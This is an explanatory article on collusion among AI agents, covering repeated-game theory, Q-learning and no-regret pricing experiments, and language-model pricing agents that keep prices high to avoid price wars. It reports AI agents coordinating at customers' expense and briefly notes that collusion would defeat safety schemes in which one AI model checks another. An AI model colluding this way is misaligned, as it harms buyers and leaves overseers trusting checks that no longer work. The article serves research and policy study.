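# Collusion among AI agents

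## What collusion is and how it holds together

Collusion among AI agents is cooperation that benefits the agents, or the people and firms they act for, by harming people outside the group or by defeating the purpose of the system they work in. An agent here is a program that chooses actions on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. In the standard example, two shops sell the same kind of kettle, and each has its prices set by an agent that can see the other shop's price. If the agents compete, each cuts its price to win the other's customers until neither can gain by going lower. If both agents instead hold a high price, because a cut by one would lead the other to cut too, both shops earn more. Some customers then pay more for a kettle, and others go without one.

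Economists worked out most of the theory of collusion for human sellers, long before anyone let software set prices. AI researchers have since taken up the subject for the added reason that developers increasingly want AI systems to check one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, points out that several promising approaches to AI safety depend on AI systems not cooperating, as when one model looks for faults in another. Collusion in such cases would leave people trusting a check that no longer works, even if it cost customers no money.

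### Cooperation and the people outside it

Most cooperation is welcome, and some researchers are trying to make machines better at it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a programme for building agents that can understand one another, communicate and keep commitments. It also notes that better cooperation benefits those who cooperate, almost by definition, but may not benefit anyone else. For example, reputation systems on illegal online markets help criminals trust each other, and bidders at an auction can coordinate their bids at the seller's expense.

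Collusion must involve more than harm to outsiders, though. A company whose staff work well together takes business from its rivals, but that isn't normally called collusion. Dafoe and colleagues use the word for cooperation that undermines competition from which society benefits. Their examples include students who share answers during an exam and journal reviewers who ask authors for money in return for a favourable review. The exam is probably the clearest case. The same students may explain the material to each other the evening before with their teacher's approval, but doing so during the exam stops it from showing what each of them knows. Competition between sellers likewise benefits society by rewarding effort, bringing out private information and helping to put resources where they are useful.

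Collusion and beneficial cooperation can look identical from inside the group. Sellers who would all earn more at a high price, but who each have a reason to undercut the others, face a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone's selfish choice leaves the group worse off. So do fishermen who share a lake. A method that keeps the fishermen from overfishing may also keep the sellers from competing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026) tests methods for sustaining cooperation among language models in such dilemmas, and warns that agents that cooperate while disregarding the interests of everyone outside their group can lower collective welfare.

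Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely spread gains in the ability to cooperate tend to do more good than harm, because the benefit to the cooperators is direct and the exclusion of others is a side effect. This argument depends heavily on the gains being widely spread, which is not the case when sellers have capable agents and their customers do not.

Traditional definitions of collusion include secrecy, and often a broken law or rule. Hammond and colleagues drop both and define it as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, because a simple trading program has nothing that could comfortably be called an intention, and existing law may not cover what it does. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may also blur. In explicit collusion the parties communicate and reach an agreement, while in tacit collusion each acts on what the others do and how it expects them to react,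 without communicating. Agents that can pass information in ways quite unlike human speech may fit neither description well. Defining collusion by its effect avoids these problems, but someone then has to establish what would have happened without the cooperation.

### Three tests that disagree

In markets there are three common ways of deciding whether sellers collude.

Under the outcome test, an observer compares prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive (Nash) price, no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The joint-monopoly price would maximise the sellers' combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive. The test measures what customers care about, and an observer with good estimates of cost and demand can apply it without knowing how the sellers reason. Because it ignores their reasoning, however, the test does not show why a price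 is high.

In the strategy test, economists look for a reward-punishment strategy that keeps prices high. A seller using this strategy responds to a rival's price cut by charging low prices for a time, and responds to the rival's return to high prices by charging high prices too. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion. The pattern can be hard to see in practice because, as Green and Porter (1984) noted in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, in the simplest theories the threat of punishment works so well that no one ever has to carry it out, so market data contain no punishments.

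The legal test is whether the sellers made an agreement. Competition law generally requires one, and high prices alone do not prove it.

The pricing of a textbook on fruit flies shows how tests for collusion can give different results. In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered the same book, and each used a simple pricing program. One program roughly matched the rival's price, while the other set its price 27 percent above the first. Each cycle therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, a rate at which a price of 100 dollars passes 20 million in a little over 50 cycles. Hammond and colleagues report that both sellers ended up asking about 24 million dollars. That price was clearly supracompetitive, but it resulted from two badly matched formulas. Neither program punished or rewarded anything, the sellers had no agreement, and they could hardly expect to profit at that price.

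An agreement or a collusive strategy can also exist without high prices. Sellers who agree on a price and then all cheat have an agreement but competitive prices. Sellers in a price war may be following a reward-punishment strategy exactly, even though customers see only low prices. Of the three tests, the strategy test seems the most informative about whether high prices will last, because if no strategy punishes price cuts, the first seller to try one can undermine the high price.

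### Why a seller might not undercut

If two sellers compete only once, each does best by charging somewhat less than a high-priced rival and taking many of its customers, so both end up at the competitive price. Promising to keep prices high would not help, because breaking the promise is profitable and no court will enforce it. Repeated competition changes this incentive, because a seller that undercuts its rivals today will face them again tomorrow.

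*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gave this argument its classic form. Its sellers choose quantities, but the same logic applies to prices. Every seller charges the high price as long as everybody has done so, and returns to competitive pricing for good after any cut. Let C be a seller's profit per round from colluding, D its profit in the round when it makes the best possible undercut, and N its profit per round under competition. Let w be the weight the seller puts on the next round relative to the present one. With a w of 0.9, a dollar of profit in the next round counts as 90 cents now, and a dollar in the round after that as 81 cents. Any chance that the market will close before the next round lowers w further.

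A seller that keeps to the high price earns C in every round, which is worth

C + wC + w²C + … = C / (1 − w).

A seller that undercuts earns D once and N ever after, which is worth

D + wN + w²N + … = D + wN / (1 − w).

Keeping to the high price is at least as good when C / (1 − w) ≥ D + wN / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and collecting the terms in w gives the condition

w ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

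The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is the cheater's profit minus the profit under punishment. A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it.

The threat is also credible, at least in one sense. Once every rival charges the competitive price, no seller can do better than to charge it too, so carrying out the punishment requires no short-run sacrifice. But Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that punishment hurts the punishers as well, so after a price cut all the sellers would gain by agreeing to forget it and start afresh. If everyone foresees that, the threat no longer deters price cuts. Farrell and Maskin show that in many games the prospect of such talks strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. The objection applies less to a program that follows a fixed rule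 and cannot negotiate, and perhaps more to agents that can talk.

The condition also leaves open how sellers reach the high price. Competitive pricing in every round is also a stable outcome, at any value of w. In their 1986 work on the folk theorem, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. The theory therefore establishes that collusion is possible without a contract, but only experiments and market data can settle whether a given set of agents will collude.

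### A market with four sellers

The market in Lee's paper, which reports an experiment with language models, is convenient for putting numbers to the condition. Four sellers offer one product each, at a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers choose one of the four products or buy nothing, according to what economists call logit demand. Each product has a score of exp((2 − p) / 0.25), where p is its price and 2 represents its quality. Buying nothing has a score of 1. A seller's share of the buyers is its score divided by the sum of all five scores, and its profit is that share times the margin, p − 1. The figure of 0.25 sets how different the products seem to buyers. If it were smaller, buyers would switch for a smaller saving.

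Lee puts the competitive price at 1.331, where each seller earns 0.0815 per round, and the joint-monopoly price at 2.054, where each earns 0.2011. The same formula gives the profit from undercutting. If three sellers stay at 2.054, each has a score of about 0.81. The fourth seller's most profitable price is then 1.605, which gives it a score of about 4.86 and attracts 59 percent of all buyers. At a margin of 0.605, it earns 0.355.

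| Situation | Price | Profit per seller | Combined profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.331 | 0.0815 | 0.326 | 1.02 |
| Joint monopoly | 2.054 | 0.2011 | 0.804 | 0.36 |
| One seller undercuts | 1.605 against 2.054 | 0.355 for the undercutter, 0.103 for each rival | 0.663 | 0.53 |

Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get from the market beyond what they pay. Moving from competition to joint monopoly lowers it by 0.66 per round, while the four sellers together gain only 0.48. The remaining 0.18 is lost to everyone because fewer sales happen, with the share of potential buyers who buy nothing rising from about 2 percent to 24 percent.

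With these numbers the threshold is (0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. The threat therefore deters any seller that values the next round's profit at more than about 56 percent of this round's. A firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year is well above this threshold. It puts a weight of about 0.95 on profits a year away, and if it changes its prices daily, its weight on the next round's profit is very nearly 1.

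The punishment does not have to last forever either, and real reward-punishment strategies usually include a return to collusive prices. Undercutting gains a seller 0.154 once, and each round of competitive pricing afterwards costs it 0.12. One round of punishment is therefore too short to deter undercutting, however patient the seller is. Two rounds are enough if w is at least 0.74, and three are enough if w is at least 0.63.

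The same benchmarks give a common measure of how collusive a market is. The collusion index is the share of the gap between competitive and joint-monopoly profit that sellers capture:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under joint monopoly. Profit rises quickly at first as prices move above the competitive level, so a modest overcharge can produce a high index. If all four sellers charge 1.60, their price is 37 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but they capture about half of the extra profit.

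The index has two weaknesses that matter when interpreting experiments. It averages over sellers, so it is still 0.70 in the round when one seller undercuts the other three, even though the collusion is breaking down. It also turns negative when prices overshoot. If four sellers all charge 3.00, each earns 0.034 and the index is about −0.4, which could be mistaken for fierce competition even though customers would be far worse off than under a cartel. Lee therefore reports a price index beside the profit index, and readers need both to tell whether a low profit index is good for buyers.

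### What weakens a cartel

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. As their number grows, each seller's share of the monopoly profit shrinks, but a lone undercutter can still take a large part of the market. In Lee's market the threshold is 0.39 with two sellers, 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and about 0.75 with ten. These figures assume that all sellers see every price and react in the next round, so they probably understate the difficulty for a large group.

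Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that collusion depends mainly on whether sellers can see one another's prices. A seller that can secretly break a price agreement will profit from it, so the members of a cartel must police one another. Stigler was thinking of private deals, such as a discount that a salesman gives to one large customer. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about each discount, a seller that gives it to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being found out, and one that gives it to 1,000 is almost sure to be. He concluded that collusion works better against many small buyers than against a few big ones. It also works well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every member of the cartel can then see exactly who cut its price. A shop that posts its prices online gives its rivals' programs much the same information.

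If rivals notice a cut only after two rounds, the cheater collects D twice, and w² rather than w must reach 0.56, which raises the threshold for w to 0.75. Stigler saw that a cartel with poor information can adapt by keeping its price closer to the competitive level, where cheating gains less. In the four-seller market, a common price of 1.60 requires a w of only 0.26 when detection is immediate and about 0.5 when it takes two rounds. Weak policing may therefore leave buyers paying a moderate overcharge rather than a competitive price.

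Even sellers who watch closely may be unable to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) compares the problem to a friendly game of dice. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may put 20 losses in 50 down to bad luck, but will conclude that the die is loaded after 400 losses in 1,000. Similarly, a seller whose sales have dropped has to decide how many bad weeks to wait before blaming a rival.

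Green and Porter built a theory of collusion around this difficulty. In their model, each firm knows its own output and the market price but not its rivals' output, and demand varies at random. A low price may therefore mean either that a rival has produced more than agreed or that demand has fallen. The firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all switch to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding.

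Oddly, no firm in the model ever cheats. The punishment removes the incentive to cheat, and every firm can work out that this is true of the others. The firms therefore know that each price war was set off by weak demand, but they fight it anyway, because skipping it would give them a reason to cheat next time. Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars, which many people had taken as a sign of failed attempts to collude, may be part of successful collusion. They also thought it natural to assume that firms would need an explicit agreement to set up such an intricate scheme, though a tacit one was logically possible. That was a judgement about human managers, and it may not hold for learning programs that try out pricing rules over very many rounds.

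Changes in demand can also make collusion harder to sustain, even when everyone can observe them. Rotemberg and Saloner found that the temptation to undercut is often greater when demand is high, because the cheater gains during the boom and is punished when demand is back to normal. If demand in the four-seller market doubles for one round, the threshold for that round rises from 0.56 to 0.72. Colluding sellers can respond by lowering their price when demand is high.

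Impatience lowers w, the weight on the future. A firm close to bankruptcy or a seller about to leave the market has a low w. A program's w depends on its design or training. An agent that maximises only the current round's profit has a w of 0, so no threat about later rounds can restrain it.

### Collusion without a threat

The agents discussed so far are rivals, each of whom would like to cheat. Hammond and colleagues point to a different kind of collusion, among agents whose interests already agree. Suppose that one developer trains all four pricing agents to maximise the sellers' combined profit. An undercut lowers that total from 0.804 to 0.663, so an agent with this goal has no reason to cut its price even in a single round. The threshold on w no longer applies, because it arose from the temptation to undercut.

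Agents may also sustain collusion without punishment because they are alike. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983. An agent facing a near-copy of itself in a one-off dilemma might reason that the copy will choose as it does, so the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect. In the four-seller market, the agent would then compare the 0.2011 from cooperating with the 0.0815 from defecting, and ignore the 0.355 from undercutting the others. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is sound, and critics object that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so undercutting earns more whatever the copy does. The dispute matters more in practice for AI agents than it did for human sellers, because many agents now run on the same underlying model.

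There is no such dispute when agents share a goal. Hammond and colleagues describe these agents as jointly misaligned, meaning that they work well together towards something that the people relying on them do not want. Hidden price cuts and impatience weaken a cartel of rivals, but they do not break up a group like this, because no member has anything to gain by leaving.

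## Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Simple learning programs start out knowing nothing about their market, and unlike human managers, they can't arrive at a reward-punishment strategy by reasoning or talking. Economists have studied what these programs do by having them set prices against one another in simulated markets, often for a million rounds or more.

### How Q-learning works

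Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every action it can take. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of what it will earn, in this round and all later ones, if it takes action a in situation s and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. For a pricing program, the action is a price, and the situation is usually the set of prices that all the sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, the program observes every seller's price and its own profit. It has no built-in model of how demand depends on price and no access to its rivals' tables.

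The program then revises a single entry, the one for the price it has just charged in the situation it was in:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + w × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for s′. As before, w is the weight on the next round. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the latest experience moves the old estimate.

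Suppose that two sellers face the same kind of demand as in the four-seller market, again with a cost of 1 per unit, and that both charged 1.78 in the last round. One program now tries 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78. The cut attracts 57 percent of the buyers and earns 0.355, compared with 0.323 for staying at 1.78. Say that the program's entry for this cut was 6.40, that the highest entry for the new situation is 6.15, that w is 0.95 and that α is 0.15. The new entry is

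0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.15) = 6.37.

The cut raised profit in that round, but the table entry for the cut still fell, because the entries for the situation that follows a cut are low. If the other numbers stay the same, the entry will fall towards 6.20 with repeated updates. Charging 1.78 in every round is worth 0.323 / 0.05, or 6.46, so the program will eventually choose the high price. In this way, the table can reflect a rival's punishment that nobody programmed in.

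A program that always chose the price with the highest entry might never find out what the other prices earn, so it picks a price at random with probability ε, the exploration rate. Developers usually start with ε close to 1 and let it shrink. Exploration costs money and makes the market noisier for a rival that is trying to learn. In an environment that follows fixed rules, Q-learning finds the best policy under fairly general conditions. This guarantee does not hold when the rival is learning too, so researchers have to run the programs to find out how they behave.

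### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work extends or disputes. Their market is the two-seller version of the one described earlier. Each seller earns 0.223 per round at the competitive price of 1.473, and 0.338 at the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from about 1.43 to 1.97. They remember only the previous round, so there are 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, a table of 3,375 entries.

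In the main version of the experiment, α is 0.15, w is 0.95 and the exploration rate after t rounds is e^(−0.000004t). About half of all prices are still random after 173,000 rounds, and about 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues treated a session as settled once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, which took about 400,000 rounds when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a great deal.

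Over 1,000 sessions the collusion index averaged 0.85, which means each seller earned about 0.32 per round. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. Prices rarely reached the monopoly level, but two sellers who both charge 1.78 earn 87 percent of the extra profit. In 28 percent of sessions both programs ended at the same constant price, in 37 percent they ended at two different constant prices, and in the rest they repeated a cycle of prices, usually two rounds long.

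Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in various ways:

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Three sellers, more exploration | about 0.75 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a cost of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| Two sellers, one with a cost of 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, larger random swings in demand | 0.70 |
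| One seller entering and leaving at random | below 0.60 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 0.70 |

Poorer learning probably explains some of the decline with more sellers. With four sellers the table has over 750,000 entries, and the programs explored for no longer than before. Unequal costs usually make it harder for human sellers to agree, because they must settle both the general price level and each seller's share. The programs still coordinated, but on prices that favoured the high-cost seller. This lowered the index, because combined profit is highest when the lower-cost seller makes more of the sales.

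### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone would not pass the strategy test, so Calvano and colleagues checked whether the programs punished price cuts. Once a pair of programs had settled into stable behavior, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

When a pair had settled at 1.78, the rival lowered its own price by about 13 percent in the round after the cut, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The program that had made the cut also priced low in that round, on average just above its rival. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. For this starting price, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent. Across all starting prices, the cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases.

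None of the programs learned the permanent punishment in Friedman's model. Random exploration would have triggered it sooner or later, leaving both programs stuck at low prices. A strategy that returns to high prices after a punishment is better suited to sellers that often undercut by accident. After a small forced cut, both programs priced even lower before they recovered, which suggests that the recovery is more than a mechanical drift back to a resting point.

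Two further checks support the same conclusion. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, so neither could react to a price cut, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When they lowered w to 0.35, just too low for even a permanent threat to sustain the monopoly price, the index fell to 0.16. Part of that 0.16 may come from the price grid, which doesn't contain the exact competitive price. Oddly, the index rose a little when w fell further, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

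In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning programs take turns changing their prices. When the programs had few prices to choose from, they also reached collusive strategies. With more prices available, they increasingly ended up in asymmetric price cycles, though prices were still above the competitive level.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

A program may keep its price high because a cut would bring retaliation, or because it has not learned that a cut would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious. The difference matters for policy because better software would remove only spurious collusion. A firm gains by replacing a program that misses profitable price cuts, but in genuine collusion, retaliation makes the cuts unprofitable.

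Several critics suspect that much of the reported collusion is spurious. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated a market in which programs buy and sell a storable good, and applied it to battery operators. The programs knew only past market prices and their own payoffs, yet quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argued that too little exploration could produce these outcomes without any sophisticated strategy. They also argued that a regulator could steer the market to a better outcome by intervening while the programs were learning.

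Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the program used in the 2020 experiment. They cut the number of prices to two, which let them work out which pairs of strategies count as collusive. The programs moved toward these strategies extremely slowly and often failed to reach them. Many of the high prices came from pairs of strategies that were not collusive.

One experiment in the 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues bears on both critiques, though the paper names neither. Two sellers offer identical products at a cost of 1 to buyers who will pay up to 2. Without memory, programs that explored at random settled almost every time on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a memory of one round, they charged high prices only when w was high, and then earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. If poor exploration explained everything, the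 programs without memory should have kept their prices high too. This seems a good answer to the general claim, but it does not show that the collusion was genuine in every session. In the main 2020 experiment, both programs were responding to each other in the most profitable way in only about half the sessions. In the others the mistakes were small, and the average loss over all sessions was 0.2 percent of profit.

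Den Boer and colleagues also reject the forced price cut as evidence of collusion, because strategies that are not collusive can produce the same dip and recovery. The 2023 paper does not answer this objection, though it does discuss a related puzzle that Epivent and Lambin noticed, which is that the programs also respond to a price increase with low prices. The dip alone is weak evidence. The finding that price cuts lost money is stronger, because Calvano and colleagues calculated it from the rival's actual responses, and it holds whether or not the rival's strategy is called collusive.

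A different explanation is that the programs' learning becomes synchronized, which Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call spontaneous coupling. They studied programs without memory in the prisoner's dilemma. While both programs defect, each one's estimate for defection falls towards the poor payoff from mutual defection. The estimate for cooperation hardly changes, because the program rarely tries it. Once the estimate for defection drops below the one for cooperation, both programs switch at about the same time, since they have had much the same experience, and both earn higher payoffs. Eventually a random trial shows that defecting against a cooperator earns even more, and both go back to defecting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes the result at moderate exploration rates as alternating phases of cooperation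 and defection.

In an extreme case that Hansen, Misra and Pai described in 2021, two identical programs with no randomness always try the same price at the same moment, so neither ever gets data on what it would earn by undercutting the other.

Banchio and Mantegazza stress that monitoring plays little part in this kind of coordination. Hiding rivals' prices might therefore do nothing to stop it, though it would weaken a cartel in Stigler's account. Calvano and colleagues accept the mechanism in their 2023 paper but point out that its conditions are narrow. Random exploration has to be limited, and programs that explore more, or that start from neutral estimates, learn to defect.

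Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared pricing programs that learn different amounts from each round. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the program charged. Their synchronous programs also work out what every other price would have earned and update all the estimates together. With the ordinary rule, prices stayed far above cost even when the programs had no memory or were set to maximize only the current round's profit. With the synchronous rule, prices fell, and den Boer and colleagues summarize the result as competitive pricing.

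Calvano and colleagues trace these high prices to the starting values. Asker and his co-authors set all the initial profit estimates far too high and relied on them to drive exploration. Each price then earns less than estimated when the program first tries it, so the program moves on to another, until its estimates match actual profits and it stops exploring. Calvano and colleagues also got high prices with such starting values, but not with random exploration. They note that the synchronous programs need information about demand that ordinary Q-learning does not, and that Asker and his co-authors had also programmed theirs to expect competitive rivals. Even so, by their reading, genuine collusion emerged where it was feasible. But real firms estimate demand, and a firm that can work out what other prices would have earned has little reason to leave that information out. Better-informed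 programs may therefore matter more in practice than the simplest ones.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that high prices require neither a threat nor a mistake, although both sides of this dispute assume that they require one or the other. Quanta Magazine presented the result to a wider public in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

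In the simplest version of the model, two sellers with no costs offer the same product to a buyer who will pay up to 1 and always takes the lower price. Competition brings the price almost to 0, while the monopoly price is 1. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the difference between what the seller would have earned by charging the best fixed price in hindsight and what it actually earned. A no-regret algorithm drives its average regret per round towards zero, whatever the rival does. If both sellers use standard algorithms of this kind, the price falls to the competitive level. The argument concerns the case where the second seller uses a different strategy.

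1. Let the second seller draw each price at random between 0 and 1 and ignore everything its rival does. It cannot threaten anyone, because its prices never respond to anything.
2. Against such a seller, a price of p wins the sale with probability 1 − p and so earns p(1 − p) on average. The best choice is 1/2, which earns 1/4. A no-regret algorithm has to do nearly as well as that, so the first seller settles close to 1/2.
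3. The second seller now makes the sale whenever its random price is below 1/2. This happens half the time, at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8 per round. The buyer pays 3/8 on average instead of almost nothing.
4. A second seller that wants profit will do at least as well as random pricing. Suppose it earns c per round. It must then be charging c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds, and the first seller could earn at least c²/8 by always charging c/2. The no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns about that much or more, so both sellers gain from the high prices.

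These round figures treat price as continuous. The proof itself uses rougher bounds and guarantees the random seller only about 1 percent of the monopoly price. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distribution of random prices for up to 200 price levels, they found an average price of about 2/e, or 74 percent of the monopoly price. The random seller spreads its prices so that the other seller earns almost the same from any price between about 0.37 and nearly 1 times the monopoly price, but slightly more at the top. The other seller then settles near the monopoly price and makes the sale in about 37 percent of rounds. The random seller makes the sale in the remaining rounds at lower prices, and the two earn about the same.

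Neither seller is making a mistake, at least when the first uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, one that could not have gained by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it was used. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the second seller can then do practically no better with any algorithm than with a fixed distribution of prices, and that the first can do practically no better against a fixed distribution than with its no-regret algorithm. An auditor who looks for high regret would have to examine both sellers, since the first would pass.

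This market counts as collusive under the outcome test but not under the strategy test. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to change. Their model has only two sellers and a fixed number of sales, so it probably overstates how high prices would go where buyers can choose not to buy. But the second seller's incentive to use a different algorithm looks robust, because if it copied the first seller's, it would end up at the competitive price with almost no profit.

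### Slow learners in real markets

Q-learning itself would be a poor tool for running a cartel because it learns so slowly. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years for that many rounds, and one that changed it daily would need more than 2,300 years. For much of that time, the program would charge real customers random prices.

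The wait also conflicts with the program's own goal. With a w of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away counts for 0.6 percent of its value today, so a firm with that goal would give practically no weight to profits after 850,000 rounds. Firms that reprice every few minutes should have a w very close to 1, but Q-learning works badly at such values, and the index begins to fall.

Training in a simulator is much cheaper, and a session of the 2020 experiment took only seconds of computing time. But what a program learns from one opponent is of limited use against another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level.

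The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the rivals in these experiments are unrealistically well matched. They use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and they start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms would need an explicit agreement to arrange this. A firm would also have reason to break it, because the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more than Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues had found that a rival could gain very little against a program that had finished learning, but they left open whether it could exploit one that was still learning, as a real program would be for years.

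Human rivals make the outcome harder to predict. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning programs learned to repeat an action that had gone well and switch after one that had gone badly. Results varied widely when these programs faced people, because people played against them in very different ways.

Den Boer and colleagues conclude that competition agencies do not yet need to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write them with collusive intent. That conclusion is based on the weaknesses of Q-learning, which other methods may not share. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which programs that learn a pricing policy directly, alongside their estimates of future profit, reached genuine collusion much faster. Den Boer and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022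 that it should certainly be possible to build a pricing program that performs well and learns to collude.

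## Language models that set prices

A large language model can set a plausible price on its first day in a market, without the hundreds of thousands of rounds that made Q-learning impractical. Its developer has already trained it on a large body of text, including textbook accounts of competition, and a firm can describe the job to it in ordinary words.

### How a language model runs a shop

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built the setup that several later experiments borrow. They revised the paper in August 2026, and the results given here come from that version. Each seller has its own language agent, and each round goes as follows:

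1. The agent's software sends the model a prompt, which is a block of text with an instruction, the cost per unit and a price that no customer would exceed.
2. The prompt also contains the history of the last 100 rounds: both sellers' prices, and the agent's own sales and profit.
3. A model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt includes two short files that the model wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights.
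4. The model writes down its observations, replaces the contents of both files and names a price. The simulator then works out what each seller sold.

The agent never sees the demand formula. Nobody tells it that its rival is a program, and it cannot send messages to the rival. Its instruction is to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars.

Keeping notes helped GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, find the monopoly price when it ran a shop with no competitor. It succeeded in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after every round. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models to pass this kind of test in late 2023. In their first three test runs, it was pricing almost perfectly within 100 rounds.

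### Small changes in the instruction

The main experiment used the two-seller market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning. Its competitive price is 1.47 and its joint-monopoly price is 1.92. Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction, which differ only in the last few lines. Both encourage the agent to explore different strategies. The first adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." The second allows risky experiments and adds that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran the market 21 times with each version, for 300 rounds per run, and gave both sellers the same instruction.

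Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second instruction, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and sellers captured about 55 percent of the gap between competitive and joint-monopoly profit. Prices were substantially higher with the first instruction, sometimes above the monopoly level, and combined profit came close to the maximum. The difference probably isn't explained by the fact about demand that only the second instruction includes. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, agents with either instruction answered yes 20 times out of 20.

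Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random and when one seller had a better product. The researchers then told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make collusion harder. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the instruction didn't say how much less later profits were worth, and in this market the threat of permanent punishment can sustain collusion if sellers value the next round's profit at more than about 39 percent of the current round's.

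GPT-4 is now an old model, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. They used only the first instruction, again in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79, 71 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but the average profit was only 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. The median price was lower, at 1.72, and the median profit was higher, at 60 percent of the way, so a few runs with very high or badly matched prices probably raised the average price and lowered the average profit. With the same instruction, GPT-4 had come closer to the monopoly profit.

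### The fear of a price war

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split the plans in the agents' notes from all 42 main runs into 88,419 sentences. They found 239 that mentioned a price war. By their measure of meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one, and about 60 percent of those came from agents with the first instruction.

Such notes might accompany high prices without causing them. To test this, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence advising against starting a price war. The model then chose its price again. They did this with three different sentences for both agents in 42 runs, starting from 12 different rounds, which produced 3,024 new prices. The new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals, in a market where the monopoly markup over cost is about 0.92. The increase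 was 0.058 for agents given the second instruction but only 0.020 for those given the first, perhaps because agents given the first were already inclined to avoid price wars.

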